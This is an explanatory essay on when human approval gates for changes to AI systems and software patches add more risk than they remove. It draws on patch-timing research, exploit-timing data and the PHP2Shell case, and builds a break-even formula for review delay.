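# When human approval of changes to AI systems adds more risk than it removes

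## What an approval gate does, and how to weigh its two risks

An approval gate is a rule that a change to a system may not go live until a named person or body has approved it. Companies have long applied such rules to ordinary software, and many that run AI systems now apply them to their models. A gate can stop a harmful change before it reaches any user. But approval takes time, and when the change fixes a known flaw, users remain exposed to that flaw during the wait.

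Operators of AI systems face this choice often because they change their systems often. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after launching the model in May 2024, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Organisations face the same choice with ordinary software whenever a vendor issues a patch, a small change that repairs a flaw. According to NIST, the US standards institute, installing a patch quickly gives attackers less time but is more likely to disrupt the organisation, because the patch has had less testing. Testing it thoroughly first makes disruption less likely but gives attackers more time.

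### What operators change, and how fast

The slowest kind of change is replacing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it answers. OpenAI starts from a base model, trains it on examples of ideal answers, and then runs reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Staff test many small adjustments separately, combine them into one new model, and evaluate it. Returning to the previous version, called a rollback, is quicker because the old weights still exist. When OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update in April 2025, it took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable during the switch.

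The system prompt contains the standing instructions an operator gives a model before the user's text. It is written in ordinary prose, and an operator can replace it in minutes. During the same episode, OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday night to reduce the fault, but didn't begin the full rollback until Monday.

Ordinary code around the model stores the conversation, passes requests along and controls settings such as how long the model reasons before it answers. This code is easy to edit, but a fault in it can be hard to see. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives dates for three changes to the company's programming tool in 2026. A lower default for reasoning effort lasted from 4 March to 7 April, a bug in the handling of old reasoning from 26 March to 10 April, and a system prompt instruction to write less from 16 to 20 April. Reversing a setting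 or deleting a line of text takes little work. Most of the time went on noticing the harm, tracing it and deciding to act. Finding the cause of the bug alone took more than a week.

A safety classifier is a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks those classified as dangerous. It typically gives each request a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which requests are blocked. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless questions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, called a safety margin, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. An operator can change the threshold as quickly as any other setting, but retraining the classifier takes longer. Anthropic had a new classifier ready on 30 June 2026, eighteen days after a US government order that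 followed the report of a bypass. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a more careful revision that took several weeks. Staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked the result.

### How a gate differs from other checks

SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, contains a formal version of the approval gate. The control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, requires an organisation to decide which types of change to control, review each proposed change of those types, approve or disapprove it after explicitly considering security and privacy, and keep a record of the decision.

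Peer review is one of several checks similar to an approval gate. A colleague reads the change while its author is still working on it. *Streamlining change approval*, from the software delivery research programme DORA, recommends peer review as a way to achieve segregation of duties, which means that someone other than the author must approve each change so that no individual controls the whole process. The traditional way to achieve this is approval from outside the team, by either a senior manager or a committee called a change advisory board. A company that refuses to deploy code without a colleague's sign-off has, strictly speaking, turned peer review into an approval gate, but it is a light one, because long delays come mainly from outside approval, where a finished change joins a queue.

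Automated tests can block a release without anyone's involvement. For an AI model, they include evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions with a method for scoring the answers. A staged rollout sends a change to a small share of traffic first, then to more if measurements stay within limits. It detects harm only after a few users have suffered it, whereas an approval gate can stop a harmful change before it reaches any users.

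OpenAI's procedure in 2025 shows how these fit together. A candidate model went through automated evaluations, then hands-on trials by experienced staff, then safety evaluations, then a test on a small number of users. The gate was only the final decision, when people reviewed the evidence from these steps and decided whether to launch.

An emergency path is a faster route for urgent changes, with review after release instead of before. Anthropic plans one for the most severe class of jailbreaks (techniques that get a model past its safeguards). Once staff confirm that a jailbreak belongs to this class, they will immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations. DORA instead advises companies to make the regular process fast and reliable enough for emergencies too. Unscheduled work also costs money. In *Information Security Trade-offs and Optimal Patching Policies*, Ioannidis, Pym and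 Williams simulated organisations that could patch on a regular schedule or whenever a patch arrived. Military organisations, which care less about cost, tended to patch their networks on arrival. For desktop computers, immediate patching wasn't worth the expense for either the military or the financial organisations in the simulation.

### Where the gate falls in the exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which a known flaw stays in service and can do harm or be exploited. Ioannidis and colleagues adopt a timeline that divides it into stages: the flaw becomes public, attack code may appear, the vendor releases a patch, and the organisation installs it. Organisations often count the window as closed when they have patched about 95% of their machines, since a few are always switched off or forgotten.

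An approval gate lengthens only the time between finishing a fix and deploying it. If engineers need eighteen days to retrain a classifier, one more day for approval adds about 6% to the total time. If they can write a new line for the system prompt in ten minutes, a day's wait for approval makes up nearly all of the total. Applying the same rule to every kind of change therefore causes the largest delay, in proportion, for the fixes that are quickest to make.

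### The 2002 model

System administrators faced this problem long before AI companies did. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) examines how long an administrator should wait before installing a newly released security patch. A patch installed too early may turn out to be broken, but if the administrator waits too long, an attacker may exploit the vulnerability first.

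Their model compares two expected costs on day t after the release:

- Cost of patching = p_fail(t) × e_recover + e_patch
- Cost of not patching = p_breach(t) × e_breach

Here p_fail(t) is the chance that the patch causes a failure, e_recover the expense of recovering from that failure, and e_patch the expense of installing the patch, which falls due whether the patch is good or bad. On the other side, p_breach(t) is the chance that leaving the system unpatched leads to a breach, and e_breach is the expense of recovering from one. The administrator should patch on the first day when

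p_fail(t) × e_recover + e_patch ≤ p_breach(t) × e_breach

Whether to delay a patch depends on how two risks change over time. As more administrators install the patch and report no trouble, the chance that it will prove faulty falls, because people know more about it even though the patch itself hasn't changed. Over the same period, the chance of a breach rises as word of the flaw spreads and attackers build tools.

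Beattie and colleagues then simplify the rule by assuming that installation costs almost nothing, which removes e_patch, and that a breach costs C times as much to clean up as a bad patch. The rule becomes p_fail(t) ≤ C × p_breach(t). They note that C could be less than one, for instance if a bad patch corrupts files unnoticed for a year.

Patching on the day when the two expected losses are equal does not in general minimise the total risk, although Beattie and colleagues say it does. Suppose that the expected loss from a bad patch is 10 on the day of release and halves every ten days, while the open hole adds an expected loss of 0.6 a day. The two are equal at about day 9, and an administrator who waits until then faces a total expected loss of 10.8. The total would be 10 if they patched at once and about 9.9 if they patched on day 2. The better rule is to wait only while one more day removes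 more expected loss from bad patches than it adds from the open hole. This requires an estimate of harm per day, which is also the most important quantity for a gate.

### What the data showed

To estimate p_fail, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in the CVE database, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Of these, 24 never received a patch. Vendors patched the other 112, and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches. By this count, about 18% of security patches were faulty when released. Three of the 19 replacement patches were also faulty.

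Under the simplified rule, that 18% is a weaker reason to wait than it looks. If a breach does ten times as much damage as a bad patch, a 1.8% chance of a breach is enough to justify patching on the first day.

Half of the 20 faults came to light within 17.5 days of release. The average was 64.2 days because a few took much longer, including one that took 500 days. In a plot of how many issues vendors had resolved by each day, the curve bends at around 10 days and again at around 30. The paper advises administrators who cannot estimate their own risk of a breach to patch at one of those two points.

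The evidence behind the advice was thin, as the researchers acknowledged. There were so few faulty patches that the bends in the curve might have been due to chance. When several vendors patched the same flaw, the researchers recorded whichever had revised its advisory last, which makes patches look worse than they were. They may also have missed patches that vendors reissued under a new notice, which would have the opposite effect. They could not measure p_breach and left each site to estimate its own.

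The timings of 10 and 30 days are out of date. They describe patches from a quarter of a century ago, when attacks peaked long after a patch was released, according to an earlier study that Beattie and colleagues relied on. Attackers now move much faster. But the paper's method is still useful. It puts the harm of acting and the harm of waiting into the same unit and compares them.

### A formula for the gate

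Beattie and colleagues considered a customer deciding when to install someone else's patch. A company with an approval gate has to ask whether users are safer when a change waits for sign-off than when it goes live as soon as the automated checks pass. The formula below adapts the 2002 comparison to that question. It is this reference's own derivation, not a published result.

Added risk = h·d + (1 − p)·f·F − p·c·B

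- h is the harm per day while the change is not in service.
- d is the delay in days that the gate causes.
- p is the chance that the change is harmful.
- f is the chance that the gate rejects a good change, and F is the loss if it does.
- c is the gate's extra catch rate. A catch rate is the share of harmful changes that a check stops before they go live, and c counts only those that the automated checks would have let through.
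- B is the harm that a bad change does if it goes live, beyond what the old version would have done in the same period.

The term h·d is the harm from waiting. The middle term is the harm from wrongly rejecting good changes, which make up a share 1 − p of all changes. The last term is the harm the gate prevents by stopping bad ones. If the sum is above zero, the gate adds more risk than it removes.

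Setting the sum to zero gives the break-even delay, the length of delay at which the harm an approval gate causes equals the harm it prevents:

Break-even delay = (p·c·B − (1 − p)·f·F) / h

Suppose one in ten of a company's changes is harmful (p = 0.1), the human reviewer catches a fifth of the harmful changes in addition to those the tests catch (c = 0.2), and a harmful change does 500 units of harm (B = 500). Any unit works if it is used throughout. Suppose also that the reviewer never rejects a good change (f = 0). The gate then prevents an average of 0.1 × 0.2 × 500 = 10 units of harm per change.

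If the change closes a hole that does 4 units of harm a day, the break-even delay is 10 / 4 = 2.5 days. If it fixes a nuisance that does 0.1 units a day, the break-even delay is 100 days. Suppose approval takes a week and the reviewer is equally good in both cases. The delay allows 28 units of harm from the hole but only 0.7 from the nuisance, while the review prevents 10 units in either case.

The next table shows how the break-even delay changes with the extra catch rate, with p = 0.1, B = 500 and f = 0 held fixed.

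| Harm per day without the change (h) | c = 0.05 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 days | 2.5 days | 6.3 days |
| 1 | 2.5 days | 10 days | 25 days |
| 0.1 | 25 days | 100 days | 250 days |

If the reviewer sees only the test results and approves whenever they are good, c is zero. The break-even delay is then also zero, so any wait makes things worse.

Wrong rejections shorten the break-even delay. For a fix, the loss F is mostly further exposure while the team argues its case and resubmits. Suppose this takes five days at 4 units a day, so F = 20, and the reviewer rejects one good fix in ten. The middle term is then 0.9 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.8 units, and the break-even delay drops from 2.5 days to about 2.

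The harm B depends on how far a bad change spreads and how soon the operator can withdraw it. An operator that releases to a small share of traffic first and can roll back quickly might limit B to 50 instead of 500. The gate then prevents 1 unit of harm per change instead of 10, and for the hole that does 4 units of harm a day, the break-even delay is six hours. A gate is therefore much more useful when harm is immediate or irreversible than when the operator can spot a mistake and undo it. A staged rollout also delays the fix for some users, and a fair comparison has to count that delay.

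These quantities are hard to measure. A company can roughly estimate p from its change failure rate, the share of changes that cause an incident or have to be undone. That figure is too low, since it leaves out the harmful changes that existing checks stopped. An operator could start estimating h for a jailbreak with the four questions that Anthropic proposes for rating severity: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs, and how easily others can find it. The answers may change during the wait. If someone publishes the technique on the second day, h jumps, and the total harm from delay becomes the sum of each day's harm instead of a single rate times d. The extra catch rate c is the least known, because few companies compare what their reviewers stop with what the tests would have stopped anyway.

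### Safety fixes and new features

For a new feature, h is close to zero, because a review of several weeks only delays a benefit that users have never had. For a safety fix, h is the harm that the flaw is doing now. A company that sends both through the same queue will rush its features or leave its flaws open, and probably do some of both.

Some software tools now make this distinction. Dependabot, a GitHub service, proposes updates to the outside code a project relies on. Since July 2026, it has waited until a new release is at least three days old before proposing it, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). It still proposes security updates immediately. The wait guards against attackers who slip malicious code into a new release, and it does little harm when the release fixes nothing urgent.

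Some evidence from real attacks suggests that a fast route limited to a minority of updates can still provide most of the benefit. *Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) compared ways of updating against a record of 350 campaigns by 86 sophisticated attack groups between 2008 and 2020. An enterprise that installed only the versions fixing publicly known vulnerabilities would have made 12% of all possible updates, and its odds of being compromised would not have differed significantly from those of one that installed everything. These were attacks on ordinary software, and they may be a poor guide to attacks on AI models.

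Two changes to a safety classifier can call for very different delays, depending on whether they loosen or tighten it. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked almost every question about biology and passed it to a less capable model. Loosening the classifier would spare students and doctors a great deal of frustration, so h was above zero. But a mistake could have helped someone build a biological weapon, so B was potentially catastrophic. Several weeks of expert comment and checking made sense, and the new version cut the number of diverted biology questions by about 85%. Tightening a classifier to close a bypass calls for a shorter delay, because each day of waiting leaves the bypass open and a mistake usually means that some harmless requests get blocked for a while.

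Bundling changes makes them harder to sort. A system prompt edit can contain a single fix, but a new set of weights usually contains many changes. OpenAI's early assessment of its April 2025 update was that several adjustments, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model too eager to please. A safety fix shipped in such a bundle takes on the risk of the other changes and has to wait for a review that it might not have needed alone. A company that wants to release fixes quickly therefore has a reason to ship them separately.

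### Who learns while a change waits

In the 2002 model, delay is useful because other people are installing the patch in the meantime. In *To Patch, or not To Patch?*, Jenkins, Wolters and Vaniea (2022) traced this process for two Microsoft patches from August 2017, using 42 web pages and 489 posts and comments. The patches had no known problems on release. Administrators who installed them began to report faults, others collected the reports and suggested workarounds, and Microsoft issued a repair, which had a security problem and needed a second repair. An administrator who waited and read the forums learned all this from other people's faults without having to install the patches first.

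Beattie and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that their advice to wait would work much less well if everyone followed it. Without early adopters there would be no reports, and the patch would be as much of an unknown on day 10 as on day 1. They added that they did not expect everyone to listen.

Many people now wait before taking updates. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects between July 2025 and April 2026 and found 135 that had set a waiting period. Nearly all of their configurations used one general delay, and 64.3% of those set it to seven days. GitHub has since made a three-day wait the default for everyone who uses Dependabot. The essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait are using everyone else as unpaid testers, and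 that the approach cannot work if everyone adopts it.

GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* partly answers this by pointing out that package maintainers, security researchers and automated scanners also examine new releases, and can do so while ordinary users wait. In September 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week, and the community caught them in roughly two hours. Waiting helps only with faults that scanners and researchers can find without victims to alert them, and GitHub says it does little against a backdoor that lies dormant. The free-rider essay proposes making the testing explicit by having the central package index hold every new release for some days while scanners and volunteers examine it, before anyone else can install it. Debian, a long-established version of the Linux operating system, already holds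 packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing edition.

A company that changes its own AI model has no earlier adopters to learn from, because nobody outside the company runs the new weights or system prompt until they are released. For the provider, p_fail(t) stays flat while the change waits in a queue, unless staff are testing it or some real traffic is reaching it. A business customer that can stay on an older version of the model for a while can watch what happens to customers who switch first.

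It therefore helps to split d into working time and queueing time, since only working time can raise c. In the earlier example, a reviewer who starts at once and spends four hours on the fix for the serious hole adds 0.7 units of exposure and prevents 10 units of harm. If the same four hours come at the end of a week in a queue, the gate adds 28 units of exposure and still prevents 10 units of harm.

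## Security patches: how fast attackers move and how long fixes wait

The risk of keeping a fix in a queue depends on what attackers do in the meantime. Security firms track this with the time-to-exploit, which is the time from the release of a patch to the first known attack on the flaw it fixes, and is negative if the attack came first. Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that investigates break-ins, and Google's threat intelligence group report that the yearly average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

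In 2018, an organisation that took 30 days to install a patch would have finished about a month before the average first attack, but in 2025 it would have finished 37 days after the attack.

### What a negative average means

The average time-to-exploit covers only flaws that attackers have exploited, and most flaws are never exploited. An administrator with a hundred new patches to install therefore can't conclude from the 2025 figure that attackers are already using all hundred flaws.

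Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports the average of −7 days alongside results from more than 500,000 hours of investigations, but does not say how many flaws the average covers or how the first attack on each was dated. Mandiant's investigators mostly see organisations that have suffered a serious break-in, and these may not be typical of everyone who runs the same software.

Even among exploited flaws, the mean time from patch to first attack can be −7 days when most of the first attacks come after the patch. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws, two of them starting 59 days before the patch and the other eight starting 6 days after it. The mean is (2 × −59 + 8 × 6) / 10 = −7 days. Yet anyone who patched within five days would have been ahead of the first attacker on eight of the ten flaws. A median, or the share of flaws attacked before the patch, would be more useful to someone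 deciding how long a review may take.

Recent years may also look worse now than they will later. If Mandiant sorts flaws by year of disclosure, its average for 2025 already includes flaws that attackers used before the patch, but not those they will first use in 2027. But investigators sometimes find an earlier attack than the one they knew about, which can lower the average. Neither effect seems likely to explain a fall of seventy days, but either could move the average by a few days, enough to change its sign.

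No approval process can shorten the time before a patch exists, but the three flaws that Mandiant saw most often in 2025 suggest that speed still matters after attackers have a head start. All three were zero-days, meaning that attackers used them before the vendor had a fix. Several groups exploited a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a business software platform, before the patch of April 2025, and several suspected Chinese espionage groups joined in afterwards. At least two groups attacked Microsoft's SharePoint server before its patches came out in late July, and three more did so afterwards. Some of the early victims were attacked before any patch could have protected them, but the later groups could succeed only where the patch was still missing.

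Late patching is also harder to make up for than it used to be. Some attackers specialise in breaking in, then pass their access to another group that steals data or demands a ransom. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, although Mandiant saw hand-offs in only 9% of its investigations. When a hand-off is that fast, a security team that plans to leave the flaw unpatched and react to the first alarm has very little time. A patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, so an organisation that installs one after attacks have begun must also look for signs of entry.

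### How long organisations take

Organisations patch flaws much more slowly than attackers exploit them. The 2025 edition of Verizon's yearly data breach study looked at exploited flaws in edge devices, the firewalls and remote-access gateways that connect a company's network to the internet. Organisations fully fixed about 54% of these flaws over the year, and the median time to do so was 32 days, which is long for equipment that anyone on the internet can reach. Mandiant's −7 days is a mean from a different sample, so adding it to this median would not give a true exposure window.

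The US government has tried to speed up patching with deadlines. When the cybersecurity agency CISA began its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in November 2021, it ordered civilian federal agencies to fix recent flaws on the list within two weeks by default, but kept the right to set a shorter deadline for grave risks. The two weeks start when CISA lists the flaw, which can be some time after the first attack.

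Patches can be slow for reasons other than approval. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) points out that organisations often install network devices and then forget about them, and they can't patch devices they don't know they have. The report advises companies to search for such devices, give each one an owner, and patch on staggered schedules so the business keeps running.

For *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (2022), Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues observed patch meetings involving eight teams at two healthcare organisations and analysed 132 delayed patching tasks from records made between 2016 and 2021. The delays had technological, human and organisational causes. The most prominent was coordination, where one team had to wait for another to do its part. Most of the delays arose while staff were deploying patches rather than finding or assessing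 them.

Coordination and approval overlap, since agreeing on a time to restart a server often means getting someone's permission. But that permission covers when the server may go down and has little to do with whether the patch is safe, so a company that abolished its safety review would still have to agree on a restart time. The study doesn't show how common such delays are, because it started with tasks that were already late. Healthcare may also be an extreme case, because hospitals can't easily switch off systems that staff are using to treat patients.

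### PHP2Shell: two years of delay, then four days too late

One security fix for PHP can be traced from the first suspicion to the first break-ins. PHP is a programming language that, by some estimates, runs on the servers behind more than 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers fixed two critical flaws, which researchers nicknamed PHP2Shell. The more serious one arose when a request used up PHP's memory allowance at a particular moment. PHP could then leave half-finished data behind, later treat it as valid, and corrupt its own memory. On a common server set-up with default settings, a stranger could use this to run commands without logging in.

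The delay began in 2024, when a developer found the first signs of the memory problem while repairing something else, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The security team drafted several competing fixes. One kind would break existing programs, another would make servers easier to crash, and a third required outside developers to change many extensions. The team needed consensus but could not agree, and it feared choosing wrongly. Work stalled and restarted over months. The Foundation, which pays for much of PHP's development, calls this a structural failure and also blames a shortage of people who understood that part of the code.

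On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif privately reported a working attack with the same root cause. OpenAI independently reported the cause the same day, and the security firm Wiz reported another line of attack on 24 August. The Foundation made repairing the flaw its top security priority, and the fix came out 71 days after Calif's report. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon had seen an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the fix.

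The fix was due on 22 October, but at around 15:00 UTC on the 20th, the identification numbers of the two flaws began to circulate online. *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) reports that the PHP team announced a release for 14:00 UTC the next day and reserved the right to release earlier if details came out. They did come out when Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, and copies kept circulating after the firm deleted it, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). The Foundation could not release the fix at once because it was still being packaged. It also accused Chainguard, a software distributor with advance access to the fix, of shipping it to customers early on the 21st and so letting attackers study it while everyone else waited. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for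 comment.

The attempt on 17 October came three days before the leak, so the leak can't explain it. Someone either found the flaw independently or learned of it through an unidentified channel. Independent discovery is plausible, since two teams of defenders reported the same cause on the same day and a third did so within two weeks.

The measured time-to-exploit for PHP2Shell varies greatly depending on the observer. OffSeq and GreyNoise run honeypots, decoy servers that record what attackers send them. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) dates the first request that resembled an attack to late on 20 October. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) dates the first related activity to the following morning.

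| Observer | Event | Time relative to the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | First attempted attack | 4 days before |
| OffSeq | First request resembling an attack | about 16 hours before |
| GreyNoise | First related activity | about 5 hours before |
| GreyNoise | First successful attack on a decoy | almost 7 days after |

A firm that had only GreyNoise's data and counted only successful attacks would record a time-to-exploit of about +7 days. Amazon's data give −4 days. The average in Mandiant's series must similarly depend on how many sensors and victims contribute to it, and on whether failed attempts count.

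Attempts grew quickly once the patch was public, reaching the millions by 22 October, according to *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026). Successful attacks were much rarer. By 28 October, GreyNoise had logged 209,276 attempts from 414 addresses, and only two attempts had worked, both from the same address. Many of the attempts may have hit decoys that weren't vulnerable, so these figures don't give a success rate for real servers, but they are a reason not to treat a count of attempts as a count of victims. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* drew the same distinction.

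*PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported on 28 October that attackers with links to China had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network connected to the US government. Whether prompt patching would have prevented this depends on whether the attackers got in before or after 21 October.

CISA put the flaws on its list on 26 October. Under the two-week default of 2021, an agency would have had until 9 November to fix them, 19 days after the patch and 23 days after the attempt Amazon saw.

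### How much of the delay was approval?

The stalled 2024 decision is the part of the PHP2Shell story most like an approval gate. The team had to agree before any fix could go ahead, and one member's doubts could hold it up. The resemblance is imperfect because the team was choosing between several unfinished designs, whereas approvers normally accept or reject one finished change.

The team's caution was also more reasonable at the time than it looks now. Nobody had a working attack, so the harm per day of waiting (h in the added-risk formula) seemed close to zero, and a bad fix could have broken software on a large share of the world's websites (a high B). Together, a low h and a high B justify a long wait. But the estimate of h was wrong, and nobody had the job of revisiting it. A rule that sends a stalled security fix to someone with authority after a set number of weeks would have helped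 more than a faster vote. The Foundation has since moved its security team towards majority decisions, and says that a fix stuck on hard trade-offs would now reach its leadership much sooner.

From 11 August, most of the delay came from work that still had to be done. Developers had to settle on a design, deal with further lines of attack that OpenAI reported as late as 18 September, and prepare distributors so that users could update at the same time. The Foundation's account doesn't mention a finished fix waiting for approval during those 71 days. The last 23 hours, between the leak and the release, were spent on packaging.

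The release left most of the work to server operators. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new package and how to tell whether it had installed. Many had no official fix to install, because the releases covered PHP 8.2 and later while the flaws went back to version 5.4. Of 5.1 million internet addresses that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal identified as running PHP, at least 758,000 reported a version that the project no longer supports. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. An operator on an old version has to upgrade, which can break the website, or patch the source code by hand.

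Some companies and governments protected themselves more quickly by taking hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. They accepted a definite loss of service to avoid a possible break-in. A shutdown or a firewall rule doesn't repair the flaw, but it lowers h while the fix goes through review.

The first fix, released in October, was incomplete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the PHP project patched seven more critical flaws in November, including one that the October patch had left open. A longer review might have caught it. But an operator who installed the October patch was at least partly protected during the weeks when the vulnerability drew the most attention, and was probably better off than one who waited for the complete fix. An incomplete fix is a much less serious failure than one that takes servers down, and a reviewer who treats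 both simply as "bad patches" will hold back too many patches.

### The formula with an exposed and an isolated system

The added-risk formula can show how much these delays matter for a company that reviews each vendor patch before installing it. In this example, a bad patch causes 1 unit of harm (B = 1) and a break-in causes 10. The example uses 18% as the chance that a patch is bad (p = 0.18), the rate Beattie and colleagues found for patches from 1999 to 2001, because there is no comparable modern count. It also assumes that the review catches half of the bad patches that automated checks miss (c = 0.5) and never rejects a good one (f = 0). The review then prevents 0.18 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.09 units of harm per patch.

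The harm per day, h, is the daily chance of a break-in multiplied by 10. The data above don't supply that chance, so the following values are assumptions:

- An internet-facing server with a flaw that attackers are already using has a 1% chance of a break-in each day, so h = 0.1.
- For an internet-facing server with a flaw that nobody is known to have attacked, suppose that one such flaw in twenty turns out to be under attack. Then h = 0.1 / 20 = 0.005.
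- An isolated server, which an attacker can reach only after breaking into something else, has a 0.01% chance each day even when attackers are using the flaw, so h = 0.001.

The table gives the added risk, h·d − 0.09, for three lengths of approval. A positive number means that the gate adds more risk than it removes.

| System and flaw | 4 hours | 1 day | 7 days | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
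| Internet-facing, attacks known | −0.07 | +0.01 | +0.61 | 0.9 days |
| Internet-facing, no attacks known | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.06 | 18 days |
| Isolated, attacks known | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 | 90 days |

A week's wait is dangerous for the exposed server under attack but harmless for the isolated one. If a firewall rule blocked nine in ten attacks on the exposed server, h would fall to 0.01 and the break-even delay would rise from 0.9 days to 9 days.

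Mandiant's averages affect the calculation by changing when h starts. If a flaw follows the 2018 average exactly, nobody attacks it for 63 days, so a seven-day review adds no risk and the gate removes 0.09 units. If it follows the 2025 average, h is already 0.1 when the patch arrives, and the same review adds 0.7 units. The seven days of attacks before the patch add another 0.7, but the comparison excludes them because they happen with or without a gate. The case for slow review of exposed systems was therefore much stronger in 2018 than it is now, even if reviewers have not become any worse.

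Approval may still be a small part of the problem. Suppose the exposed server takes 32 days to patch, the median in Verizon's study, and approval accounts for two of them. The whole wait costs about 3.2 units. Dropping the gate would save 0.2 units of exposure and lose the 0.09 that the review prevents, for a net gain of 0.11. The other thirty days would still cost 3 units, and a manager who wanted to reduce the risk should start with those. (These sums slightly overstate the harm, because they count each day's 1% separately. The chance of at least one break-in over 32 days is 27.5%, not 32%.)

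### What carries over to a hosted AI service

A company that hosts its own AI model avoids much of the work that delayed PHP's users. It knows which servers run the model, can retire old versions when it likes, and doesn't have to persuade millions of operators to install anything. Hosting firms for ordinary software already work this way to some extent. Before the PHP release, the company behind Laravel, a popular toolkit for building websites in PHP, was working with the Foundation to get patched versions into the system images of its own hosting services as quickly as possible.

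Once these other delays are gone, approval makes up a larger share of the remaining time. If approval took two days and deployment took 24 hours, as OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o did, approval would make up two thirds of the time between decision and completion, compared with 6% of the 32 days in the patching example. Each day of approval does no more harm than before, but an AI provider that wants to shorten the exposure window after a fix is ready has few other delays to cut.

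Central control increases both the risk from delay and the risk from a bad update. If a provider has a million users, one day's delay leaves all of them with the flaw for another day, and one bad update reaches all of them unless the provider releases it in stages. When h and B grow in the same proportion, the break-even delay does not change. Rushing a fix is also dangerous at this scale. In December 2025, Cloudflare hurried out a change to block React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, and the change took many of its customers' sites offline.

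These figures don't transfer to AI models. Beattie's 18% is the failure rate for small repairs to ordinary programs. Retraining a model can alter its behaviour on subjects unrelated to the fault, and nobody has published a comparable failure rate for such changes. Mandiant counts from the release of a patch, partly because a published patch helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. That is why Chainguard's early release angered the PHP Foundation. A provider that hosts its model doesn't distribute its fix, so attackers can only send requests and notice that a trick has stopped working. For hosted models, it is therefore more useful to count from the day the trick became known.

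Many faults in AI models also cause harm without an attacker. From the day it went live, OpenAI's over-eager GPT-4o update affected people who were using the model normally. Time-to-exploit doesn't apply to a fault like that. The harm per day depends on how many people use the model and how severely the fault affects each of them.

A provider is better placed to estimate h than the PHP project was. The PHP developers could not see the servers that ran their code, so they had to learn about attacks from Amazon and honeypot operators. An AI company handles every request itself. While a fix is being prepared, the company can search its records for the reported technique, if its privacy rules allow it to keep and search them, and count how often people have tried it and how often it worked. It could use those counts to decide whether the fix should wait for a reviewer or go out before review.

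Developers can't fix every AI system centrally. Business customers who stay on an older version of a model don't receive fixes made to the newest one, and those who write their own system prompts have to correct any mistakes in them. A developer that publishes its model's weights, much like the PHP project, can release a better version but can't make anyone install it.

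## Change approval boards: do outside reviewers catch bad changes?

In the examples so far, a reviewer catches either a fifth or half of the bad changes that automated tests miss. If the real figure is close to zero, even a short wait for approval adds risk. The best-studied reviewer is the change advisory board, a committee from outside the team that made the change. Most of the evidence about these boards comes from surveys of people who work in software.

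### How a board works

Many companies adopted boards along with ITIL, a widely used framework for running IT services. An engineer with a finished change fills in a request, which typically describes the change, the systems it affects, the test results, a proposed release time and a way to undo the change. The board questions the engineer and then approves the request, rejects it or asks for more work. An approved change waits for its slot in the release calendar. *The New Change Management*, from the research firm Forrester, describes the classic version, in which the board meets every two weeks.

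If engineers finish changes evenly over the fortnight between meetings, the average change waits seven days. Using the figures from the first worked example, a board would have to catch 56% of the harmful changes that tests miss to justify waiting that long to fix the serious hole, but only 1.4% to justify the same wait for the nuisance.

Firms keep boards partly because of rules on segregation of duties. According to DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, sources of these rules include the payment card industry's security standard and the NIST risk management framework that US federal agencies use. Compliance managers also need evidence that someone authorised each change, and a board's records provide it.

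Neither purpose requires a committee, because peer review also separates duties and the development platform can log each approval. DORA suggests combining peer review with automatic limits, such as a block on any change that would raise computing costs above a set amount, even if a colleague has approved it. ITIL doesn't rule out a lighter process either, according to an essay on the site Continuous Delivery (2010), although engineers often blame the framework for slow approvals.

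### What the surveys found

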